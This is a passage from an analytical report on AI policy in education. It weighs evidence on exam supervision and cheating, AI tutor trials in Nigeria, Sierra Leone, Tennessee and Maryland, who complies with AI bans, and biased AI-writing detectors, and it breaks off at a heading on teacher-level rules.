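Until the end of 2024, students at the university could use AI only if their teacher allowed it. From the first semester of 2025, they could use it by default, except in exams and tests. In the second semester, the university began sorting assessments into secure and open ones. It plans secure assessments for each degree as a whole, so not every assignment has to take place in an exam room.

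The full rules have been in force for only three semesters, which is too short to follow one class through a three-year degree. To judge the rules, the university would need to compare how students perform on the same secure questions before and after the change.

The plan can reward students who rely on AI if open work carries many marks. Suppose open assignments make up 60% of a course and a secure exam 40%. A student who has a chatbot do her assignments might get 90 on them and 40 in the exam, for an overall mark of 70. A classmate who does her own work might get 65 and 70, for an overall 67, although she knows far more. A university can prevent this by giving open work little weight or by requiring students to pass the secure part. Either change makes the exam matter more, so Sydney's plan could end up close to England's.

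### What supervision does to cheating

During the pandemic, universities moved their exams online at short notice, often without supervision. *How Common is Cheating in Online Exams and did it Increase During the COVID-19 Pandemic?* (Newton and Essex, 2023) reviewed 19 studies in which 4,672 university students answered questions about cheating. The share who admitted cheating in online exams was 29.9% before the pandemic and 54.7% during it. The most common reason they gave was that they had the opportunity.

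Newton and Essex warn that most of the studies surveyed whoever was easiest to reach, and that students probably under-reported cheating. Results from the pandemic period also varied widely, so how much cheating increased is uncertain. Remote supervision, such as monitoring by webcam, seemed to reduce cheating, but few studies tested it.

Rates of admitted cheating do not show how much cheating affects marks. *A Meta-Analysis of Test Scores in Proctored and Unproctored Ability Assessments* (Steger, Schroeders and Gnambs, 2020) combined 49 studies and found that people scored 0.20 standard deviations higher on average without supervision. The gap was larger on questions whose answers they could look up. These were ability tests, so the gap in a school exam could be different.

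Unsupervised exams can still rank students fairly well. *Unproctored online exams provide meaningful assessment of student learning* (Chan and Ahn, 2023) followed 2,010 students in 18 courses at Iowa State University who switched from supervised in-person exams to unsupervised online ones partway through the spring 2020 semester, when campuses closed. Students who did well under supervision generally also did well without it, with a correlation of 0.59 between the two sets of scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

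A correlation shows whether students stay in roughly the same order, but not whether their marks are inflated. If every student had gained ten marks by looking things up, the correlation would be the same. Chan and Ahn's result is therefore compatible with a lot of cheating.

The result also predates chatbots. In 2020 a student who wanted to cheat had to find the answer in her notes, on a website or through a friend, and then recognise it as the right one, which was easier for students who knew the subject. A chatbot gives a full answer to the weakest student as easily as to the strongest. On the American maths placement test, supervised and unsupervised results on word problems moved in opposite directions after ChatGPT's release. But the Michigan study found that students' earlier test scores predicted their grades in take-home courses as well as before. Unsupervised marks have probably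 not become meaningless everywhere, but a school can't tell from the marks alone whether its own have.

### What schools lose by relying on exams

An A-level history student who writes a long essay over several weeks has to find evidence, reject a first draft and change her mind, which she can't do in a two-hour exam. Ofqual concedes in its advice that taking away the internet can stop students from showing the full range of their research skills. If Ofqual removes history coursework, schools may also stop teaching these skills, because teachers have little time for work that doesn't count towards the grade.

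The loss is smaller in subjects where an exam can copy the task. Ofqual's proposed computing GCSE includes a compulsory, supervised on-screen test of practical skills. Schools could similarly have students write essays in class over several lessons, on computers without internet access. Controlled assessment in England worked roughly like this, and its problems in the sciences suggest that schools would need firm rules and outside checks.

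The new GCSEs would also have shorter exams. Ofqual (2026) estimates that its cap on exam times would save the average student, who takes eight or nine GCSEs, 2.5 to 3 hours if it applied to all subjects. However, Kenney (2026) reports concern that shorter English literature exams could encourage cramming. When an exam is the only source of marks, each question counts for more, and students have more to gain from guessing which topics will come up.

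Moving marks into exams would probably lower them, even if nobody had been cheating. Richardson (2015), in *Coursework versus examinations in end-of-module assessment*, reviewed the research on university courses and found that students tend to get higher marks when coursework counts. This gap was similar for men and women and for students from different ethnic groups, which suggests that a move to exams would not harm one of these groups much more than another, at least at university. A college that made the change would have to explain the lower average grade to students and employers.

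Exam anxiety is a common objection, and it is unpleasant whether or not it lowers marks. Anxious students do get lower marks, but students who know less have more reason to be anxious. Theobald, Breitwieser and Brod (2022), in *Test Anxiety Does Not Predict Exam Performance When Knowledge Is Controlled For*, followed 309 German medical students as they prepared for a major exam. Anxious students did no worse than less anxious students who knew as much before the exam. Medical students have already done well in many exams, so the result may not apply to anxious 15-year-olds.

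Disabled students may lose more, because coursework lets a student who tires quickly or writes slowly spread the work over weeks. In an exam, that student depends on the school to arrange extra time, rest breaks or a separate room. Ofqual (2026) told exams officers in January that approvals for such arrangements had risen, particularly for 25% extra time. Each arrangement needs space and often another member of staff, so a system with more exams also costs more to run fairly. Ofqual proposes stronger accessibility requirements for exam boards in the new GCSEs.

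### Oral exams as a partial answer

An oral exam can check whether a student understands work she did at home. If she can explain why she chose her sources and what would change her conclusion, she has learned something, even if a chatbot helped with the draft. Ofqual already advises teachers to have this conversation when they suspect AI use. Having it with every student would catch more cases without singling anyone out.

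In *Oral versus written assessments*, Huxham, Campbell and Westwood (2012) randomly assigned 99 biology students to answer the same questions aloud or in writing. The students who answered aloud got higher marks, and the researchers found no sign that the oral format put any particular group at a disadvantage. Students tended to be more nervous about speaking, but many thought it was more useful. The experiment can't show whether the marks were higher because students could show more of what they knew or because examiners mark more generously face to face.

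The main drawback of oral exams is the time they take. Examining 150 students for ten minutes each takes a teacher 25 hours for one assignment, before writing any comments. She also hears different students on different days, so the later ones can find out what she asks. Examiners also know who is speaking, whereas written exams can be marked without names. Oral exams are therefore more practical as short checks on a few important pieces of work than as a replacement for essays. The programming course that paired AI with code interviews used them this way.

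Spoken assessment may also return in England for its own sake. Ofqual is considering how to make spoken language count towards the GCSE English language grade, as it did before the 2015 reforms.

### Phones and smart glasses in the exam room

If more marks come from supervised exams, more students may cheat in them. In England in summer 2025, 2,225 malpractice cases, or 44% of all student cases, involved students taking a phone or another communication device into an exam. The figure includes only cases where staff found a device and the student received a penalty. It does not show how many students looked anything up.

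The trend does not suggest a surge caused by chatbots. Cases involving only a device offence rose from about 1,780 in 2022 to 2,110 in 2023 and were at the same level in 2025, although far more students had a chatbot on their phones by then. Exam boards also became stricter, disqualifying students in 24% of these cases in 2025, up from 14% in 2022.

These figures can't show whether moving marks into exams also shifts cheating there, because the share of marks from exams barely changed over those years. They do provide a baseline for the A-level subjects that may lose coursework. If phone cases rise in history but not in maths after the change, cheating has probably moved into exams.

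Searches suggest that the official count is too low. Schools Week reports that one London school found 20 phones in three years by searching pupils with scanners, or about seven a year. The national figure works out at about one case a year for every three schools. The gap is large, even though the London school may have started searching because it had a problem, and a phone found at the door may never become a malpractice case.

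Wearable devices are harder to find than phones. A student has to take a phone out of a pocket, but glasses with a camera can read the question while the student looks at the paper. *Ofqual must move 'fast' on smart tech cheating* (Kenney, 2026) describes social media advertisements promoting AI-enabled smart glasses, invisible earpieces and vibrating dog collars as ways to cheat in exams. Ofqual does not report smart glasses separately, so nobody knows how common they are in exam rooms. In his November letter, Bauckham told exam boards to have staff trained to spot wearable devices by summer 2027 and asked what else they could do.

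Cheating in an exam is still harder than cheating at home. The student has to buy a device, get it past staff and risk the whole qualification, whereas a chatbot at home is free and the teacher usually can't prove anything. Supervision probably reduces total cheating even if some of it moves into exams, but this depends on how well staff supervise. A school with loose supervision may produce exam marks that look more trustworthy than coursework marks but are no more reliable.

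### Whether students practise more for a closed-book exam

Supervised exams protect learning only if students respond by doing their own practice. There is some evidence that the type of exam affects how students prepare. In *Expectancy of an open-book test decreases performance on a delayed closed-book test*, Agarwal and Roediger (2011) found that students who expected to have the text remembered less on a later test without it. Similarly, a student who expects to have a chatbot in the exam has less reason to learn the material.

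Experience in schools is less encouraging. Monthly closed-book exams do not seem to have stopped most AI users in the Chinese county from outsourcing their homework. More and more of the American students in Glass and Kang's study stopped benefiting from homework, even though their exams counted.

One reason may be that the exam is far away and the homework is due tomorrow. Another is that students who copy often don't notice that they are learning less, as in the Turkish trial. Shorter, more frequent tests deal with both. Pennebaker, Gosling and Ferrell (2013), in *Daily Online Testing in Large Classes*, replaced the usual exams in two large university classes with a short laptop quiz in every lesson. The 901 students scored about half a letter grade higher on identical questions than 935 students the same lecturers had taught in earlier years. The grade gap between students from richer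 and poorer families halved.

The two groups took the course in different years, so something else may have changed between them. The quizzes may also have worked by getting students to come to class rather than study at home. Either would help a school worried about AI. With a ten-minute paper quiz at the start of a lesson, a student finds out on Tuesday that she can't do the problems her chatbot did on Monday, and the school doesn't need a new exam hall. These quizzes test small pieces of knowledge, though, so a history teacher would still need a supervised way to assess a long argument.

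## AI tutors used under a teacher's direction

Teachers can have students practise for closed-book exams with an AI tool in lessons, which a full ban would prevent. The tutor with guardrails in Turkey avoided harm but did not raise exam marks, so how much students would lose under a ban depends on whether other tutors have done better. In trials in Nigeria, Sierra Leone, Tennessee and Maryland, results ranged from a gain of about 0.3 standard deviations to a loss of nearly 0.4.

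### After-school English in Nigeria

De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, tested an after-school English programme in nine public schools in Benin City in June and July 2024. The students were about 15 years old and worked in pairs at a computer with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that then ran on GPT-4. They had two 90-minute sessions a week for six weeks. In each session, a teacher gave them an opening prompt that told the chatbot to act as a tutor, then walked round the room to keep them on task. The average student attended 72% of the sessions, or about 13 hours.

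More students applied than the programme could take, so the researchers assigned places by lottery. The winners scored 0.31 SD higher than the losers on a paper test at the end of the programme. That test included questions about AI and digital skills, which would be easier for students who had just spent weeks using a chatbot. The gain was 0.24 SD in English alone and 0.21 SD on the school's own end-of-term exam, which covered much more than the programme did. The exam result is the best guide to what students learned, because the researchers had no part in the exam.

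Students who lost the lottery had their normal school day and nothing afterwards. The trial therefore shows that about 13 extra hours of English with a chatbot and a teacher in the room are better than no extra English. Ordinary lessons from a teacher for the same number of hours might have worked as well.

About 64% of the winners took the final test, compared with 50% of the losers, who formed the comparison group. The gain stayed positive when the researchers recalculated it under the best and worst assumptions about who was missing. It fell to 0.16 SD when they left out the largest school, which had a third of the winners.

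Students with better earlier marks and students from richer families gained more. Some poorer students had rarely or never used a computer before the sessions. Girls gained more than boys, but the researchers warn that one girls' school with low earlier scores influenced this result.

De Simone and colleagues also project gains of 1.2 to 2.2 SD from a full school year of sessions. They assume that students would learn as much in the thirtieth week as in the third, which a six-week trial can't show. The median effect they cite for education trials in poorer countries is 0.10 SD, so a school should not plan around the projection.

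World Bank staff ran the trial with money from the Mastercard Foundation. San Martin and Sajid (2025), who check the bank's research, reran the code and reproduced every table and graph. This rules out calculation errors but can't make up for the missing test scores.

### Maths lessons in Sierra Leone

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in 48 Grade 7 and 8 maths classes at 12 government-supported schools in Port Loko District. In autumn 2025, half the classes used Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini chatbot that guides students by asking questions. Google asked their teachers to use it in two of the four weekly maths periods for eight weeks. The teacher introduced the topic, pairs of students worked through it with Gemini on a shared device, and the class then discussed what they had learned.

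The other classes had ordinary maths in all four periods, and their teachers received the same training. Gemini replaced half of the usual lessons for the students who used it, so they got no extra teaching time, unlike the Nigerian students. They used it for about 15 hours on average, more than the 12 hours Google had asked for.

Their maths scores rose by 0.26 SD relative to the other classes, with a plausible range of 0.03 to 0.49 SD. Dropout was a smaller problem than in Nigeria, since 1,637 of 1,763 students took the final test, according to the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics trials.

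Students who started out stronger in maths gained more. The effect was 0.195 SD larger for each SD of starting maths level, which implies a gain of about 0.45 SD for a student one SD above average and about 0.06 SD for a student one SD below. Google suspects that weak reading, low motivation and unfamiliarity with computers held the weaker students back. A school that copied these lessons would probably widen the gap between its strong and weak students.

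Google's analysis of the chat records found that students mainly sought direct answers in only 5% of conversations, whereas students in Turkey with the plain chatbot mostly asked for the answer. The difference could come from the tool's design, from working in pairs, or from the teacher having set the task, but the trial can't show which. It also can't separate the effect of Gemini from the effects of other things only these classes had, such as the devices.

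Google, which makes Gemini, ran the trial with Fab AI and published the report itself. But it registered its analysis plan in advance and hired an outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, to write and run the tests. Google says this is the first report from a series of trials in several countries, so the later ones will help show whether the result is typical.

### Remedial maths in Tennessee

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports the longest of these trials, which ran for two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. Students there who are behind in maths attend a daily session of 25 to 40 minutes in a small group with a teacher or specialist. In randomly chosen grades at each school, these students practised on Khan Academy, a website that picks exercises based on each student's last test result. An AI tutor, Khanmigo, was available beside every exercise and gave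 hints but not answers.

Scores rose by about 0.06 standard deviations (SD) per school year on average, and by 0.08 SD in the second year, when students practised more. Both gains are less than one mark on a test with an SD of 10. The researchers found no clear differences between groups of students, but the trial could have detected only large ones.

Students rarely used the tutor. In the second year, 96% messaged it at least once, but the median student messaged it in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor was ready for a keen student, but "most students don't use it that way."

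Oreopoulos and Low conclude that the gains resemble those from Khan Academy without AI. But no group in the trial used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so the comparison relies on a separate study of Khan Academy. That study estimated a gain of about 0.005 SD per hour of practice in a typical classroom and 0.009 SD in the most efficient ones. The gain in Tennessee was 0.007 SD per hour. Khanmigo may have added something, but practice on Khan Academy alone could explain the gain.

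A companion experiment in the same district, *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026), did compare software with and without AI. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues randomly gave AI help to some of the more than 6,000 middle school students practising on a different maths program. After a mistake, students with AI help were more likely to get the next attempt right. On a test a week later, their advantage was marginal and mostly limited to material they had practised.

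In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, the website's founder, Sal Khan, prefers a larger figure from the Tennessee paper, 0.14 SD, which estimates the effect of a full year in the programme. Students leave remedial maths when they improve, so the researchers scaled up the average gain to allow for those who had left. This assumes that the programme did nothing for students after they left, so 0.14 SD is probably an upper limit.

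Khan Academy supplied data and advice but, according to Khan, did not design or run the trial. The money came from the Smith Richardson Foundation, two Canadian research councils and J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials.

Students in Arizona used a different AI maths tutor more regularly. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that teachers there assigned problems on a website called Goblins, where students could talk aloud to a cartoon version of their teacher. About half of the 6,000 students solved at least two problems a week, and they scored 0.11 SD higher than similar students who used it less. Accelerate, the nonprofit that commissioned the study, wants a randomised trial because the students who did more problems may have been keener to begin with.

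### A study assistant at the University of Maryland

In autumn 2025, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose which of 30 instructors at the University of Maryland would add an AI study assistant to their courses (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*). The courses had 2,379 undergraduates in total. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and drew on course materials the instructor had selected.

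Final grades were 0.37 SD lower in sections with the assistant than in other sections of the same course. Across all the courses the gap was 0.29 SD, which was just short of statistical significance. Students with the assistant also posted, submitted work and took quizzes much less often on the course website. The estimated grade loss was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to college.

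These students had much less direction than those in Sierra Leone. Instructors could choose a tutoring mode that led students towards an answer, but the default mode gave the answer. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only two instructors had the tutoring mode on at the end of term. He also stresses that only about 15% of students with access ever used the assistant, and that about 40% of those used it once.

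The loss is hard to believe because only 15% of students used the assistant. If all of it fell on them, each would have lost about 2.5 SD, enough to move an average student into the bottom 1% of the class. Either offering the assistant changed how other students behaved, or the grades differed for some other reason. With only 30 instructors, a few strict markers in one group could produce a sizeable gap.

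Liu and colleagues say the result has to be interpreted in light of the other AI tools students could use. An instructor who introduces an official assistant may make students feel freer to use ChatGPT for the rest of the course. But if students were having AI do more of their homework, their homework marks should have risen, as they did in China. In Maryland, homework marks stayed level or fell.

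The university built the assistant, and its provost commissioned and co-authored the study, so both had reason to hope for a good result. Palmer (2026) reports in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* that the university is still holding off on offering the assistant to all students.

In the trial by Li and colleagues, instructors designed their own AI tools and had much better results. They had technical help from the researchers, and most required students to try a problem before seeing the answer. The outcome measure was also more reliable than Maryland's, because exams without AI are harder to distort than final grades. But the courses were mostly in applied maths and technology, and the trial was too small to show which tools worked.

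### What students without the tutor had

| Trial | Students without the AI tutor had | Use by students with it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | Normal school day, nothing extra | About 13 hours in six weeks | +0.21 SD on the school's exam |
| Sierra Leone | Ordinary maths lessons for the same time | About 15 hours in a term | +0.26 SD |
| Tennessee | Small-group remedial maths, often with other software | About 11 hours of practice in the second year, little of it with the tutor | +0.06 to 0.08 SD a year |
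| Maryland | Same courses without the assistant | About 15% ever used it | −0.37 SD in sections of the same course |

The Tennessee gain was the smallest of the three, and its comparison group had the best alternative. Fourteen of the 18 schools used some maths software in their ordinary remedial sessions, so the trial mostly compared two kinds of structured practice. In Sierra Leone the alternative was weaker because qualified teachers are scarce, especially in rural areas. Teachers there said Gemini had shown them new ways to teach familiar topics, help that a well-trained maths teacher would need less.

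Converting these gains into years of schooling hides the difference. Google equates its 0.26 SD gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries, which implies that a typical year there adds only about 0.15 to 0.2 SD. A modest gain therefore looks like a lot of schooling, and a district in a rich country can't expect its students to move ahead by a year.

The quality of the alternative doesn't fully explain the results, since students in the trial by Li and colleagues gained as much as those in Sierra Leone, even though their comparison group was also in university courses. Google and Eedi's *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a small British trial, had an even stronger comparison. In it, 165 students at five secondary schools got help by text chat, either from a human tutor or from an AI whose messages a human tutor checked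 first. Students with the AI did 5.5 percentage points better on later problems on new topics. But the human tutor could correct any message, so the result doesn't apply to a chatbot that answers a class of 30 directly.

### What a ban gives up, and what happens at home

American middle schools may lose little by banning AI if they can keep the software and switch off its chatbot. In Tennessee, where the program cost about $15 per student per year, most of the gain seems to have come from practice, which Khan Academy offered long before Khanmigo. A school loses that gain if a company can't separate the AI from the exercises, which New York found was the case with some of its programs. Students would lose more from a ban in a place like Port Loko, where the lessons with Gemini were clearly better than the usual ones.

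Supervised use could also change how students use AI at home. A student who gets used to hints in class may start asking for hints on her homework, or she may learn how capable chatbots are and have one do the whole worksheet. In Tennessee, about one message in eight was a minimal reply such as "idk" or a request for the answer. A student who can't get the answer from Khanmigo can ask another chatbot after school.

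The researchers in these four trials reported no measure of whether students outsourced homework outside the programme. Li and colleagues say that learning outside class is typically unobserved. The closest evidence comes from Contractor and Reyes, who saw more rule-breaking among students allowed AI, but this was on a test in the same session, not at home.

The exam results give some indirect evidence on whether lessons with AI led many students to outsource their homework. Any resulting damage would have lowered their scores, so the gains in Nigeria, Sierra Leone and Tennessee are net of it. The two African trials offer only weak reassurance, because the programmes lasted weeks, while the losses in China built up over about six months. In Tennessee there was more time for damage to appear, but students hardly talked to the tutor, so they may have picked up few habits from it.

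As a rough calculation, suppose a school where every student has a chatbot at home copies the Sierra Leonean lessons and gets the same 0.26 SD gain. If each student who then starts outsourcing loses 0.84 SD, as the average AI user in the Chinese county did in maths, about 31 new outsourcers per 100 students would cancel the average gain. If the gain were 0.07 SD, the middle of the Tennessee range, about 8 would be enough. The Chinese figure may be too high, in which case it would take more outsourcers to cancel either gain.

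Future trials could measure the outsourcing directly by asking both groups about it before and after the programme.

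## Who complies with a ban and who bears its costs

A ban on AI in homework depends on students' willingness to obey it, which varies. If the homework is part of their grade, students who obey can end up behind those who don't.

### An imaginary course in Norway

In *Will Artificial Intelligence Get in the Way of Achieving Gender Equality?*, Carvajal, Franco and Isaksson (2024) tested whether men and women respond differently to a ban. Between November 2023 and April 2024, they anonymously surveyed 595 students during lectures at the Norwegian School of Economics, a selective business school.

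Each student read about an imaginary eight-week course on environmental policy in which the professor either explicitly allowed ChatGPT during coursework or forbade it. The researchers randomly assigned each student one version, then asked how likely the student was to use ChatGPT throughout the course. The table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

| | ChatGPT allowed | ChatGPT forbidden |
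|---|---|---|
| Men | 87% | 67% |
| Women | 83% | 46% |

When the professor allowed ChatGPT, the difference between men's and women's intended use was small enough to be due to chance. A ban cut women's intended use by 37 percentage points and men's by 21, leaving women's 21 points below men's. Two-thirds of the men intended to use ChatGPT whether or not the professor allowed it.

Women with the best school grades reacted most strongly to the ban. Most of them intended to give up ChatGPT, though they were as keen as men to use it when the professor allowed it. Men reacted about equally regardless of their grades. This result is less certain than the overall gender gap, because only 328 students reported their grades, 145 of them women. Dividing the women into five grade bands and two versions of the course leaves about 15 in each group. The researchers also hadn't planned this analysis.

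Women were more likely to see AI use as dishonest. Half of them disagreed that using ChatGPT on assignments was equivalent to cheating, compared with 64% of men. But men and women still responded differently to the ban after the researchers adjusted for such attitudes and for students' backgrounds and experience with AI. The researchers suspect that women are more inclined to follow rules and that the best female students care more about what professors think of them, but they did not measure either.

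The experiment measures intentions, and students who say they would obey a rule in an imaginary course may still use a chatbot when they have two essays due in the morning. Women may also have been more reluctant than men to admit that they would break a rule. Carvajal and colleagues argue that this reluctance would not easily explain why the academically strongest women reacted most, but their argument relies on results from the small groups.

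In December 2023, one school published clear guidelines on using AI in its courses. Men were more likely than women to say they used AI all the time in surveys taken before then, but not in those taken afterwards. The later group was smaller and made up of different students, so this is only a hint that clear permission changes what women do.

### Later evidence on compliance

Contractor and Reyes's survey at Middlebury, *Generative AI in Higher Education*, found a much larger response to a ban. Just over half of the 634 students said they would be likely to use AI in a class without restrictions, but only 13% said they would be in a class that banned it. At the Norwegian school, the share likely to use AI under a ban was roughly 57% for men and women combined.

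Part of the difference may come from how the researchers posed the question. Each Norwegian student saw one rule, while each Middlebury student rated every rule in turn. A student who has just said she would use AI freely in one class can tell that she is expected to report less use in the next class if it has a ban.

Middlebury students guessed, on average, that 43.5% of their peers use AI in classes that forbid it, about three times the share who said they would be likely to do so themselves. Gossip probably explains some of that gap, but some students may also have understated their own intentions.

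At Middlebury, too, women cut their intended use more than men. The 2025 version of the paper reports a fall of 49.6 points for women and 40.1 for men, but only 37.8 for all students, which can't be right if the three figures measure the same thing. The direction agrees with the Norwegian result, but the sizes are too doubtful to use. Black students also cut their intended use more than others, though the survey included only about 23 of them.

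These surveys assume that students know the rule. *Knowing the Rules Is Not Enough* (Bischof, Schön and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 151 students in computing-related degrees at a university in Hannover in late 2024, the year their department issued its first AI guidelines. More than half were unsure whether their own AI use complied. Students who knew the rules behaved much like those who didn't, and most used private accounts rather than tools the university provided.

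Students interviewed for *Wording Matters* (2026) said they decided whether to comply by weighing the consequences of disclosing their AI use and the likelihood of enforcement. When a syllabus was vague, they decided for themselves what was allowed, often distinguishing between copying a chatbot's text and using the chatbot as a tool. One student whose instructor openly permitted AI and asked only for attribution treated attribution as routine.

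There are fewer records of actual behaviour. The pasting logs from the programming course show that a ban can prevent some AI use, but they cover only one course at one university. All of this evidence comes from adults in higher education, and a 13-year-old may respond differently to a teacher's rule.

### What obedience costs

Suppose a college bans AI in take-home essays but can't detect it, and using a chatbot adds 10 marks to an essay. If students behaved as the Norwegian students said they would, men's average mark under the ban would be 6.7 marks higher than without AI, and women's would be 4.6 marks higher. Men would gain about 2 marks more than women because they would break the rule more often. If the college allowed AI, the difference would be less than half a mark.

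The advantage could reverse in a closed-book exam, because the students who obeyed the ban did their own practice. In the Chinese county, boys lost more than girls in exams, mostly because they used AI more.

Carvajal and colleagues worry about a different harm, the loss of AI skills. They asked 1,143 Norwegian managers to rate invented job candidates whose profiles listed expertise in either generative AI or Microsoft Office. Among women with top grades, those with AI expertise scored 7.6% higher, while men got no such premium. In *Reveals gender gap in AI tool usage among students* (Folkestad, 2024), Isaksson says that banning AI could unintentionally push women further behind.

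Their own data give some reason for doubt. The researchers also had students write a prompt to get ChatGPT to name an optical illusion. Among students in the top fifth by grades, 46% of women's prompts and 39% of men's succeeded, although women with good grades used AI much less. Using it less did not seem to have weakened this skill. The managers were also rating a line on a CV in 2024, when such lines were probably rarer than they are now. A woman who obeys a ban in one course can also learn to use AI elsewhere.

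### Income, race and paid tools

American teenagers from lower-income homes are more likely to rely heavily on AI for schoolwork. Pew Research Center's *Demographic differences in how teens use and view AI* reports on a survey of 1,458 teenagers in autumn 2025. One in five of those in households earning under $30,000 a year said they did all or most of their schoolwork with chatbots' help. The share was similar in households earning $30,000 to $75,000, but only 7% in households earning more.

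About six in ten Black and Hispanic teenagers had used chatbots for schoolwork, compared with about half of white teenagers. The gap is fairly new. Illingworth cites an earlier Pew survey from late 2024, in which 31% of Black and Hispanic teenagers and 22% of white teenagers had used ChatGPT for schoolwork. A year before that, the three groups had used it at the same rate.

A ban that cut everyone's AI use by the same proportion would therefore change the schoolwork of poorer teenagers most. Whether that would help them depends on what they use AI for, which the income figures don't show. A student who does schoolwork "with chatbots' help" could be copying answers or getting an explanation that nobody at home can give. The pattern may also not hold outside the United States, since in PISA the students who did not use AI tended to come from poorer families.

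Most of the college students surveyed don't pay for AI, which limits the divide between those who can afford a subscription and those who can't. At Middlebury, 11% of AI users paid for a tool when a standard subscription cost about $20 a month. *A Systematic AI Adoption Framework for Higher Education* (2026), which appears to use the same Hannover survey, found that 19 of 129 AI users paid, mainly for more features and better answers. At the Norwegian business school, 23% of men and 11% of women had a paid account.

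Schools and colleges can narrow that divide by buying access for everyone, which a ban rules out. But students have to know about it. Middlebury gave its students free access to a premium version of Microsoft's Copilot, but only 10% of them knew about it.

### Equal rules and unequal effects

Supporters say that bans treat every student alike, and critics say that bans widen gaps. Illingworth makes both points. He argues that bans widen gaps because a child whose parent can recognise a chatbot's invented references carries on much as before, while a child without that help is left with a phone and no guidance.

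The first claim describes the rule and needs no data, but it doesn't show that the rule affects students equally. Even enforcement can differ. Under a phone ban, Florida schools gave more in-school suspensions to Black students. Data support the second claim for gender, but they cover only intentions. For income, there is evidence about who uses AI, but New York and Los Angeles have not yet published anything on whether students with less help at home lose more when access at school ends.

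Bans may widen income gaps, but the evidence is indirect and mixed. In PISA, poorer students were less likely to have had lessons in judging AI's answers, and a ban could remove the few they get. But students who were already ahead gained most from supervised AI in Nigeria and Sierra Leone, and the estimated grade loss at Maryland was larger for students whose parents had not been to college. If that pattern holds in ordinary schools, removing classroom chatbots would harm weaker students less than critics fear.

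Critics also sometimes overstate what a ban prohibits. Chalkbeat quotes Richard Buery, who runs the Robin Hood Foundation, a New York anti-poverty charity, calling the city's policy a blanket ban "without exceptions". His examples were educators using AI to prepare lessons for parents to use at home and to get faster feedback on classwork. The policy bars AI from grading, but it still lets teachers use AI to prepare such lessons and contains exceptions for students.

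### Honest students whom detectors flag

A student can obey a ban and still be accused of breaking it. The best-known evidence that this risk is unequal is a 2023 study in which Liang and colleagues tested seven AI detectors on essays that Chinese students had written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. According to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), the detectors wrongly labelled a large proportion of these essays as AI-generated, and one flagged nearly 98% of them. They rarely misjudged essays by native speakers.

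Some detectors look for predictable wording and sentences that vary little. Chatbots tend to write that way, and so do people writing in a second language with a limited vocabulary. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that teachers and detectors may also mistake autistic students' writing for AI, though the evidence is anecdotal.

Turnitin, which sells a widely used detector, responded to the 2023 study by reporting a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than 300 words, the minimum length it recommends. That would be reassuring for a long essay but less so for a paragraph of homework, and the company has a commercial interest in the result.

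AI detectors in 2026 still vary enormously. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) uses 135,389 pairs of texts from a professional editing service. Each pair contains a non-native speaker's academic manuscript and the same manuscript after a native speaker edited it. Comparing the two versions holds the topic and ideas constant, which comparing different writers can't do.

Across 13 detectors, the share of human-written texts wrongly labelled as AI ranged from 0 to 100%. The same edits raised the AI score in some detectors and lowered it in others, so whether better English protects a student from suspicion depends on which detector her school uses. The texts were research manuscripts, and error rates could differ for schoolchildren's essays.

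A difference in error rates can concentrate false flags on a small group. Suppose 1,000 students each submit an essay, 100 of the students are English learners, and a fifth of the essays in each group are by AI. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of the honest essays by native speakers and 10% of those by English learners, it would flag about 7 honest native speakers and 8 honest English learners. English learners would then receive more than half of the false flags, though they are only a tenth of the students.

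These studies count flags, and a flag becomes an accusation only if a teacher acts on it. Asking students whether a teacher has wrongly accused them would help, but some guilty students would also say yes. A school could learn more by recording every accusation, the teacher's evidence, the outcome, and whether the student was disabled or an English learner.

### Exceptions for disabled students and English learners

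New York City Public Schools has the most detailed exceptions to its ban of the three systems. It exempts any assistive technology in a student's Individualized Education Plan, which sets out a disabled student's special education, or in a 504 plan, which lists adjustments for a disabled student in ordinary lessons. The exemption covers both the software and the screen time. The staff and parents who draw up the plan decide what the student needs, and the law requires the city to provide it whatever its AI policy.

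The exemption is therefore strongest for students who already have a plan. The policy also lets disabled students keep necessary tools that no plan requires, but without the same legal guarantee. Until a boy with undiagnosed dyslexia gets a plan, he depends on his school to decide that a tool is necessary. Families who know how to ask for an assessment will probably get a plan sooner than families who don't.

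English learners also keep "necessary tools", but the policy names no team to decide which tools qualify. One school might allow a program that translates and rewrites a student's sentences, while another allows only a dictionary. The choice matters because language help is one of the more defensible uses of AI. At Middlebury, non-native speakers often said they used AI to proofread their work.

An English learner who uses the exception to correct her grammar with an approved tool may hand in the kind of text that detectors flag, and a teacher who doesn't know about the exception may take the flag as proof of cheating. On a strict reading, New York's rule against using AI to make decisions about students would stop the teacher from marking her down because of the flag, since detectors are AI software, but the policy does not mention them.

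Los Angeles has not announced any exceptions to its AI block, though federal law still requires the district to provide whatever a disabled student's plan specifies. English learners there have no comparable guarantee for an AI tool. If the block continues beyond this school year, a student who arrived from Guatemala in August will have no AI language help on her school laptop, while a classmate who speaks English at home will lose much less.

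## Teacher, school, district or government: who should decide

Senior administrators in Los Angeles decided that the student from Guatemala would have no AI help on her school laptop. In many other American districts, her teacher would have decided. Britten (2026), in *The National AI Policy Landscape in K–12 Education*, sorted the published rules of 122 districts and schools in 38 states by how strict they were. Of these districts and schools, 44% let students use AI only with their teacher's permission, 17% restrict it tightly, 7% prohibit it, and 31% have a formal plan for using it or actively promote it.

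### Rules left to each teacher

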